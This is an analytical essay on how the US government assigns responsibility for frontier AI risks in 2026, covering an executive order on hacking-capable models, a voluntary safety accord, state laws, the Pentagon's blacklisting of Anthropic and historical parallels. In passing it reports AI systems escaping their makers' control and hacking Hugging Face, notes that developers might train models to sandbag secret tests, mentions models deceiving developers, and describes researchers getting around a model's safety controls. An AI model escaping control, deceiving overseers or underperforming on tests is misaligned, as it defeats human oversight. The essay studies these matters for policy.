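Donations could not cover these costs. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, but received only about $130 million. In 2019 it opened a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. By September 2026 it was seeking at least $30 billion more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

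| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Planned capital spending in 2026 by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta | About $650 billion |
| OpenAI's funding target, September 2026 | At least $30 billion |
| AI research by federal agencies outside defense, per year | Roughly $3 billion |
| The Commerce Department's AI testing center, per year | $10 million |

The first figure is the companies' forecast from early 2026, and it overstates their spending on frontier AI because it includes data centers for ordinary cloud customers. The federal research figure leaves out the Pentagon, whose AI research is hard to separate from its purchases of drones and software. These problems are small compared with the gap, since OpenAI's target alone would pay for ten years of civilian federal research.

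### Why companies paid

The early commercial demand that Buchanan and Collins emphasize partly explains why companies built frontier AI. They add that AI needed huge data centers, which cloud companies already knew how to run. Their explanation fits the years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 better than the years before, since OpenAI had very little revenue while it was building its first large language models. In the 2010s, the important demand came from inside the big internet companies. Google used neural networks to rank search results and translate text, so better research could be profitable without new customers.

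High costs explain why universities fell behind, but not why the government did. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, took perhaps $5 million of computing to train. The Energy Department had ordered a $600 million supercomputer the year before, so it could easily have afforded to train a rival model if anyone there had thought it worthwhile.

Talent is a better explanation. The share of new AI PhDs in North America who went into industry rose from about 40% in 2011 to about 70% in 2022. Very few went into government, which pays much less. Buchanan and Collins cite a Georgetown University study of the years 2010 to 2021, which found that 70% of the top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. Many of them would have struggled to get a security clearance, but a determined government can work around this. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he built the first reactor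 for the Manhattan Project in 1942.

Another reason companies built frontier AI is that it has so many uses. The Air Force knew that it wanted missiles, but a program that could draft a letter, write code and summarize a lawsuit did not belong to any agency's mission. It had thousands of possible buyers, each with a modest use for it. This also helps explain why responsibility for its risks is scattered, since the technology was relevant to every agency's work but no agency saw all of it as its job.

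The government also chose not to compete. In 2021 a commission that Congress had created urged it to raise civilian AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, about ten times what agencies spend. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on shared computers for academics. Congress funded only a small pilot, which relied partly on computing that companies donated. But by 2021 companies already had the best researchers and the largest data centers, so even $32 billion a year might still have left the government behind them.

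I find no single explanation sufficient, but the order of events favors commercial usefulness.

Unlike a half-finished atomic bomb, which was worthless, each generation of neural networks did something useful and helped its makers raise money for the next. No one had to ask Congress for billions of dollars before knowing whether the idea would work.

### How private the technology is

Some people object to calling frontier AI "privately built" because the label leaves out what the public contributed. DARPA and the Energy Department helped pay for Brook, a Stanford project that let programmers use graphics cards for general-purpose computing. Brook's lead developer later created the Nvidia software on which most AI now runs.

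Companies also need public help to keep growing. Buchanan and Collins cite Anthropic's estimate that AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power in the United States by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses. New power lines and plants need government permits, foreign researchers need visas, and companies want help against foreign spies. Buchanan advises Anthropic and other AI companies, so he has a stake in the case for public support, but the need for permits and visas is not in doubt.

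The objection is right about where AI came from, and that history gives taxpayers a fair claim to some of the benefits. It doesn't give officials any control, because frontier AI companies, unlike the biologists who depended on NIH grants, can do without federal research money. Permits are a more promising source of influence, since a company can't run a data center without electricity, but they deal with land, pollution and the power grid. An official who approves a transmission line has no authority to ask what the data center's models can do.

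### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The June 2026 order is the government's main attempt to learn what a frontier model can do before outsiders get it. The text in the Federal Register sets out this process:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", which include finding weaknesses in computer systems and breaking into them.
2. They set a threshold. The NSA's director decides whether a model crosses it and becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the head of CISA and the White House's cyber and science advisers.
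3. A developer that wants to take part can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might be power companies or banks that need time to find and repair their own weaknesses.

The 30 days therefore come before the partners get the model, and the public may wait longer. The order sets neither a length for the partners' head start nor a test that a model must pass before general release.

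Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) described the administration's restrictions on Anthropic's models as a move to create a licensing regime, despite the order's refusal of mandatory licensing. This is a fair description of the policy, but the refusal limits only its own section of the order, so the Commerce Department can still use whatever powers it has under export law.

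Companies have reasons to take part even though the order contains no penalty for refusing. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. They also think the voluntary system could become the foundation for stricter oversight.

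Outsiders can't tell how well the process works. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House finalized the detailed rules in August but had not published them a month later. Fortune (2026) reported that only companies that might choose to participate would see them. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director would not name the participants. Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and a hacker could learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to the companies' names or the rules for choosing partners.

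The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centers take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. But many depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they would be a better check on the companies than on the NSA.

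The NSA may be the best judge of a model that is good at hacking, but it is also a likely customer, because it has its own uses for one. Three days after the order, the president signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### What the order leaves out

Only a model's ability to hack counts toward the threshold. A model that was bad at hacking but could teach a beginner to grow a lethal virus would not qualify, though Buchanan and Collins report that several leading AI thinkers consider that kind of danger plausible. They also list mass unemployment, discrimination, the concentration of economic power, and accidents in which a system acts against its makers' intentions. The order has no process for any of these risks. The Congressional Research Service sees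 a wider shift from AI safety under President Biden, such as making models follow human values, to security against threats like cyberattacks.

Another gap is that the review begins when a developer plans to share a model. A company that keeps a model for its own use never has to offer it for testing, though the model could still be stolen or escape the company's control.

The narrow focus is defensible as a first step. Hacking ability is easier to measure than most of these dangers, the NSA understands it, and Anthropic had repeatedly warned about its Mythos model's hacking skill. Much of the order deals with defense, including help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. But a developer could complete the process without any official asking about biology.

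### The Commerce Department's testing center

One civilian office has the broader job of assessing AI models. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official language. The office is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

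ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The $10 million is also about 1% of what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends. The center hired a director in April 2026, but he was gone within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

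CAISI can't require a company to give it access to a model, so it has relied on agreements, beginning with Anthropic and OpenAI, that let it test major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these early agreements left out other frontier companies and did not provide for telling the public about the tests. The center published some of its research but has stopped, and in August Congress began asking why.

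Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center attention and money. Both could happen, but the end of publication worries me more than the reporting line, because outsiders would need to read a finding to notice that it had been softened.

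### Duties by promise

The White House accord of 29 September assigns duties to companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it after a run of incidents in which AI systems escaped their makers' control, including one in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes what they agreed to do:

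- monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended
- give oversight staff enough power to keep models from breaking into other systems
- let outsiders assess the models
- have an independent committee of the board review reports on these controls.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement. Basu notes that the one-page text mentions future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stronger measures. The administration has not explained how it will check that the companies comply, so the accord gives no agency a duty.

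The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has a duty to coordinate. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads it and that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Its members include the Pentagon's technology chief and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, whose agency can act against companies that deceive consumers. Trump told the group to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. The same mixture of promotion and protection caused trouble at the Atomic Energy Commission.

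The three main proposals in Congress would all put a new Commerce Department regulator in charge of frontier AI, but their other requirements differ, according to Hashim and colleagues. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm outsiders, and let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. Their prospects look poor for now. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that House Speaker Mike Johnson calls consensus "elusive".

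### A dangerous model that no one has released

Suppose a large California company finishes training a model in December 2026. In the company's own tests, the model gives a beginner workable instructions for making a dangerous virus. The company has not released the model, but its engineers have started using it.

| Body | Must the company tell it? | Can it order a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | No | No |
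| CAISSI | No, unless the company has agreed to | No |
| Commerce Department's export officials | No | It can restrict foreigners' access |
| Super Intelligence Force | Unclear; it demands reports of security incidents, without a stated penalty | It has shown no legal power to |
| California's emergency services office | Yes, in a periodic summary, if the company finds a catastrophic risk from its own use of the model | No |
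| The company's board | Its committee should see reports on safety controls, under the voluntary accord | Yes |

No federal law requires the company to report the result. Two years earlier, Biden's AI safety order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, and Trump later rescinded it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to filling this gap. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety plan, and must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The law defines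 a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The state could therefore learn about the virus instructions months after the company did. Companies must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These deadlines would apply if the model caused harm, or if it deceived its developers in a dangerous way outside a test designed to provoke deception, but a worrying test result does not count as an incident. Employees who assess these risks can report a serious danger sooner, and the law protects them from retaliation.

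The emergency services office can't stop the company from using or releasing the model. If the company had promised in its safety plan to hold back such a model and then released it, California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the main duties cover. The company could also change its plan, as long as it published the new version with its reasons. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, but like California's law it requires a report only after an incident.

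Even these state duties may not last, because in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy. He can't repeal the laws himself, and Duball notes that Congress has tried and failed to override them.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is the only federal official who has halted a frontier model with a legal order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains the likely mechanism. The Commerce Department can send a company a private letter saying that it needs a license for any activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to firms selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but had never used one so broadly.

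A model that helped people make a virus would fit this power better than Anthropic's models did, because biological weapons are weapons of mass destruction. But the order would still restrict only foreigners. American engineers could keep using the model, and the company could in principle release it to Americans after checking their citizenship. In June, Anthropic instead cut off every customer, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), presumably because it could not quickly tell who was foreign.

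Federal officials would also have to know about the model. In June the warning came from another company, Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around the safety controls on Anthropic's models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes tense calls between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and officials including the treasury secretary, the national cyber director and Lutnick. One official said that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Anthropic replied that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but nobody could check the claim because officials had not published a standard.

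If the company released the model and someone used it to start an outbreak, the victims would have to sue. Federal law doesn't require AI companies to insure against such a disaster, and there is no compensation fund, government indemnity or cap on what a company might owe. The courts are only beginning to decide how far developers are liable. A class action in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack accuses OpenAI of violating a California law on computer access. Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply.

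## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic: what the state can demand as a customer

The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on too many limits, less than four months before the Commerce Department restricted the company's models over a gap in their safety controls. The Pentagon was one of Anthropic's smaller customers and could not get the contract terms it wanted by bargaining, so it used two laws that let it shut a supplier out of military work. A San Francisco court has ruled against the Pentagon under one of these laws, and a Washington court has ruled for it under the other.

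### From contract to blacklist

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the government's relationship with Anthropic broke down. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model could pick and attack a target without a human decision.

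That fall the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts.

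The distrust grew after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record said that the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Pentagon officials said this made them doubt whether the software would keep working in a crisis. Amodei assured them that Anthropic had no objection to how they had used it.

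Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a company's products from military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

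At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

### Essential and dangerous at the same time

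Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, stressed that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other. Using the Defense Production Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the label implied that the company endangered it. Officials could reply that a product can be valuable even if its maker is unreliable. But they said they feared that Anthropic would secretly alter its models, and forcing the company to work for the military would have given it more reason to do so.

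The government's later behavior also makes the fear hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Michael had led the negotiations and written the four-page memo that justified the label. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the NSA had begun using it.

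Hegseth never carried out the threat to compel supply, so no court had to decide whether he could. The Defense Production Act works best for moving an order to the front of the queue or increasing production of something a company can make. In 2020 President Trump used it to make General Motors build ventilators. President Biden used it on AI companies only to demand information. The Commerce Department's rules under the act let a supplier turn down an order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were such terms. An order to retrain Claude without its built-in restraints would have been even harder to defend, because Anthropic did not sell such a product.

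### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes with similar wording. Congress wrote the first in 2010 for the Pentagon's national security systems and the second in 2018 for federal purchases of information technology more generally.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same first two acts, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
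| Which court decides | A federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026 | The Pentagon won 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Lin held that the 2010 law is about hidden sabotage, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on its contract terms. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic answered that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government did not rebut this evidence. It argued that Anthropic might poison a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

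That left distrust as the government's reason. Lin traced the distrust to Anthropic's public criticism and concluded that officials had punished the company for protected speech. They had also skipped required steps. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss milder measures, though the law requires it. The Pentagon's own rules called for a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time.

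The D.C. Circuit read the 2018 law more broadly in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. Lin discussed one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. The majority did not think the Pentagon needed to show bad intent. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skillfully controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, a supplier that trains its model to refuse certain tasks can qualify as a risk.

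The majority was not reassured by the argument that an installed model stays the same, because the military will need newer versions and Anthropic shapes each one. It also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its statements about AI policy. Bot Mutiny reports that the judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Both courts can therefore be right about the statutes, but they disagree about why the government acted.

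Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only deceptive acts meant to subvert a system. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between obeying the secretary and being officially labeled a security threat.

The majority has a point about future versions, since a promise about today's model may not hold for next year's. But every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. If that is enough to justify a designation, the secretary can choose which suppliers to designate by how well he gets along with them. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that Congress's statements about the law point to different threats from those covered by the majority's dictionary definitions.

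On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction, but the split vote also makes a rehearing more likely. The government had separately appealed Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. They have announced no settlement.

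### A small customer with a large threat

If the Pentagon spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, it would pay Anthropic $100 million a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $5 billion in August 2025 and $14 billion in February 2026. The agreement was therefore worth at most 2% of revenue soon after the Pentagon awarded it, and 0.7% by the time of Hegseth's ultimatum. Chipmakers had stopped giving in to the Pentagon's demands when it still accounted for a much larger share of their sales.

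Exclusion threatened far more revenue than the agreement provided. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the combined measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. Even $2 billion, the lowest figure that fits this description, would be 20 times the yearly value of the agreement and about 14% of annual revenue at February's rate. Most of the lost revenue would be from other companies. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

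Anthropic made the estimate itself, assuming that all the measures stay in force. The government cited news of the company's rapid growth in spring 2026 as evidence that the measures had done it little harm. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had blocked the measures since March. The Washington judges were less concerned about the money. When they refused in April to suspend the designation, they called the harm a "relatively contained risk" to one company and weighed it against interfering with military purchasing during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

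The two final rulings let the government keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work on them, but Lin's decision blocks the ban across all federal agencies. It also blocks Hegseth's order that contractors cut every commercial tie with Anthropic, an order the government admitted had no basis in law. Lin reasoned that the government acts as a sovereign when it punishes a company's dealings with third parties, so it can't defend such punishment as a customer's ordinary freedom to choose.

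The Pentagon also had other sellers. Hegseth told Amodei that many vendors had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's contract allowed all lawful purposes, but the company said the contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, partly by citing existing laws and policies against them. Amodei called these protections "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance a few days later.

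The two companies' positions therefore differed less than the government's reaction suggests. The difference still mattered because limits that rest on current law and policy can disappear when officials change those laws or policies, and Anthropic wanted limits that would survive such changes.

### Who decides how the military uses AI

The Pentagon was defending a principle, shared by most democracies, that elected officials and their appointees decide how to fight, not companies. Voters can remove a president and Congress can investigate a general, but neither can dismiss Amodei. A commander also needs to know in advance what a tool will do. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. If that is accurate, no military could reasonably accept such an arrangement. Defense News' *US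 appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas describing the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

Anthropic was defending a manufacturer's freedom to refuse uses that it believes its product cannot handle safely. An engineer who knows that a part will crack under load should tell the customer, even a military one. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude, so it knew the model's failures better than its customers did. The Pentagon's policy requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but the department can rewrite that policy.

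This argument is better for weapons than for surveillance, because whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer is a technical question. Anthropic has no special authority to decide whether the government should assemble detailed profiles of Americans from data it can lawfully buy, which is a political question. Like any company, it is free to decline the work, but Congress should set the rule for everyone.

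Both principles allow the two sides to stop working together. The Pentagon could have let the agreement end, told contractors not to use Claude in its systems, and bought from someone else. Lin's ruling leaves it free to choose its suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. Neither principle clearly justifies trying to cut a company off from most of American business.

The dispute was about permission to use a model, and neither court decided who is liable for the damage it causes. Suppose an AI system wrongly identifies a bus as a military vehicle and a drone destroys it. American law generally protects a military contractor from liability for a faulty design if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about. A general-purpose model has no such specifications for choosing targets. The government is largely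 immune from claims over combat, so the victims' families might have no one to sue.

The dispute also did not make the Pentagon responsible for the dangers Claude poses to anyone else. The supply-chain laws cover the risk that a product might fail the government, not the risk that it could help a stranger make a virus. A model with no restraints would cause the Pentagon fewer of the problems it complained about. The Pentagon's role in testing new models comes from Trump's voluntary order, not from this dispute.

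### Whether the state will take over

Hegseth's threat to compel supply revived an older prediction that the government will eventually take control of frontier AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that some form of government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no start-up could be trusted to guard such a powerful technology. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such a project could provoke rivals into sabotaging it.

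A government project would be very difficult to start now. In 1942 the Army had no atomic companies to buy, but today the Constitution would require the state to pay fairly for any company it took, and the valuation OpenAI was seeking in September 2026 exceeded a year's US defense budget. The president also can't simply seize a company. President Truman took over steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and in 1952 the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorized the seizure. Congress did authorize the takeover of the railroads in the First World War, and the government returned them in 1920. A similar emergency could make a takeover possible, but without one it is unlikely by 2028.

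In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke proposed a more gradual version. They argued that Washington could tighten its control through many separate powers without owning the laboratories. Much of what happened in 2026 fits this forecast. The government blacklisted one developer and used export law to take its models off the market. It also got a rival to delay a release by asking, and got three companies to pause research on code-breaking. It had already taken a 10% stake in Intel, although Intel was a chipmaker that needed money.

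"Nationalization" is still too strong a word for this. Officials influenced who could buy a model and when, but they did not choose what the companies trained, whom they hired or how they spent their profits. The measures also came from different departments with different aims. The Pentagon wanted Claude to refuse less, the Commerce Department wanted its safeguards to be harder to evade, and the NSA wanted to use Mythos. Two of the harshest measures did not last. The Commerce Department withdrew its order after 18 days, and Lin struck down the government-wide ban.

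Private companies will therefore probably keep building frontier AI through 2028, with officials intervening more often and more forcefully. The government already depends on these companies, much as it depends on SpaceX for launches, and its own science program uses their models. This forecast could be wrong if an AI system caused a disaster, a war with China began, or a leading developer ran out of money and needed a government rescue. The United States took 61% of General Motors in a 2009 rescue and sold its last shares in 2013.

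Even a large increase in government control over companies would not settle who is responsible for the risks. The government would have to answer, at least to Congress, for a laboratory it owned, but it can use threats, private letters and purchasing rules to influence what companies do while leaving them and the public to bear the consequences.

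## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Civilian nuclear power and private space launch have the clearest risk owners of the nine technologies, and the state built both. Under the hypothesis, the internet should also have a clear risk owner, but it has none. The table below compares the cases and shows how many years passed from each technology's first use outside the laboratory until an agency gained binding power over its dangers.

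| Technology | Funder | Builder | First buyer | Control point | Triggering event | Years to a risk owner | One owner or several | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Federal government | Contractors | Army | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Atomic bombings, 1945 | 1 | One at first; civilian and military split since 1975 | Reactor owners up to about $16 billion, then victims; taxpayers at weapons sites |
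| Space launch | Federal government | Contractors | Armed forces and NASA | Launch sites | First private launch, 1982 | 2, counting from that launch | One for launch, several in orbit | Insurers, then taxpayers if Congress agrees, then the company |
| Computers and microchips | Armed forces for computers, companies for chips | Universities and companies | Armed forces and NASA | Government orders, until private sales overtook them | Dispute over the NSA's role, 1984–87 | 42, and only in part | Several | Usually the customer |
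| Internet | Pentagon and National Science Foundation | Contractors and universities | Federal research agencies | Undersea cable landings, few others | Morris worm, 1988 | None after 57 | Several, none in charge | Users |
| Strong cryptography | Governments in secret, federal grants in public | Academics and companies | Federal agencies and banks | Exports, until 2000 | Publication of public-key cryptography, 1976 | None after almost 50 | Several | Users |
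| Biotechnology | Federal grants, then investors | Universities, then companies | Drug companies | Grants, pathogen samples, DNA orders | Scientists' letter, 1974; anthrax letters, 2001 | 0 for products; none for much private research | Several | The company, if a lawsuit succeeds |
| Consumer drones | Private investors | Companies, mainly DJI | Hobbyists | Radio approval of new models | No single event | 3 to 6 for accidents; none for attacks | Several | The pilot, who may be uninsured |
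| Social media | Private investors, then advertisers | Companies | Advertisers | App stores and hosting companies | 2016 election; Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | None after 22 | Several | Victims, until juries and states won in 2026 |
| Frontier AI | Private investors, after decades of public grants | Companies | Consumers and businesses | Advanced chips and large data centers | Models skilled at hacking, 2026 | None after 4 | Several | Unsettled; victims must sue |

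Some entries in the table are judgment calls, especially the triggering events, but the table supports only half of the hypothesis. The five technologies that academics or companies built all ended up under several agencies, as predicted. But so did computers and the internet, whose first buyer was the state. In the United States, responsibility is usually divided no matter who builds the technology, so the few cases where a single agency is responsible are the ones that need explaining.

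### Aviation: an industry that asked for a regulator

Orville and Wilbur Wright paid for the first successful airplane with profits from their bicycle business. The War Department had put $50,000 into a rival machine by Samuel Langley, which fell into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights flew in December 1903. The government later became an important customer. It bought military aircraft in the First World War, and the Post Office ran a money-losing airmail service from 1918, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*. But the government never owned the industry, and in 1925 Congress began to hand the mail routes to private contractors.

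The Air Commerce Act of 20 May 1926 made one department, Commerce, responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents, whereas the hypothesis implies that several agencies should have shared the risks. A History.com article by Kennedy dates the first scheduled commercial flight to 1914, about 12 years before a department became responsible for the industry's risks.

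The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* recounts that aviation companies had pushed for federal safety standards. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, describes an airline industry with inadequate aircraft, no liability insurance, hardly any airports and a skeptical public. A federal certificate could reassure passengers and insurers. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs considers this not quite accurate, because manufacturers distrusted one another and the aviation lobby often could not agree on what to ask for.

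The military might have become responsible for civil aviation instead. General Billy Mitchell's allies in Congress wanted a single department for all aviation, civil and military. President Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which advised keeping the two apart and putting civil aviation in the Commerce Department. Officials therefore passed over the part of the government with the most flying experience. Almost sixty years later, the government also chose not to give NASA responsibility for private rockets.

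The new regulator was not very independent. The act also told the Commerce Department to foster air commerce. William MacCracken, a lawyer who had helped write the act, became the first head of the department's aviation branch and left in 1929. The next year he chaired meetings about airmail routes, most of which went to the three largest airlines. Senators investigated the apparent favoritism, and Congress held MacCracken in contempt for refusing to testify. When a crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935, the department had to investigate it even though its own navigation aids were under suspicion. Congress moved civil aviation to a separate agency in 1938.

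### Medicines: a disaster with a bill already waiting

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug used to treat streptococcal infections. The company's chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

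Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the company had labeled it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no authority. The FDA's commissioner complained of having to rely on a "technical and trivial charge". The Commerce Department was in a similar position with Anthropic's models in June 2026, when officials who feared that the models were dangerous also had to use a law that did not address safety.

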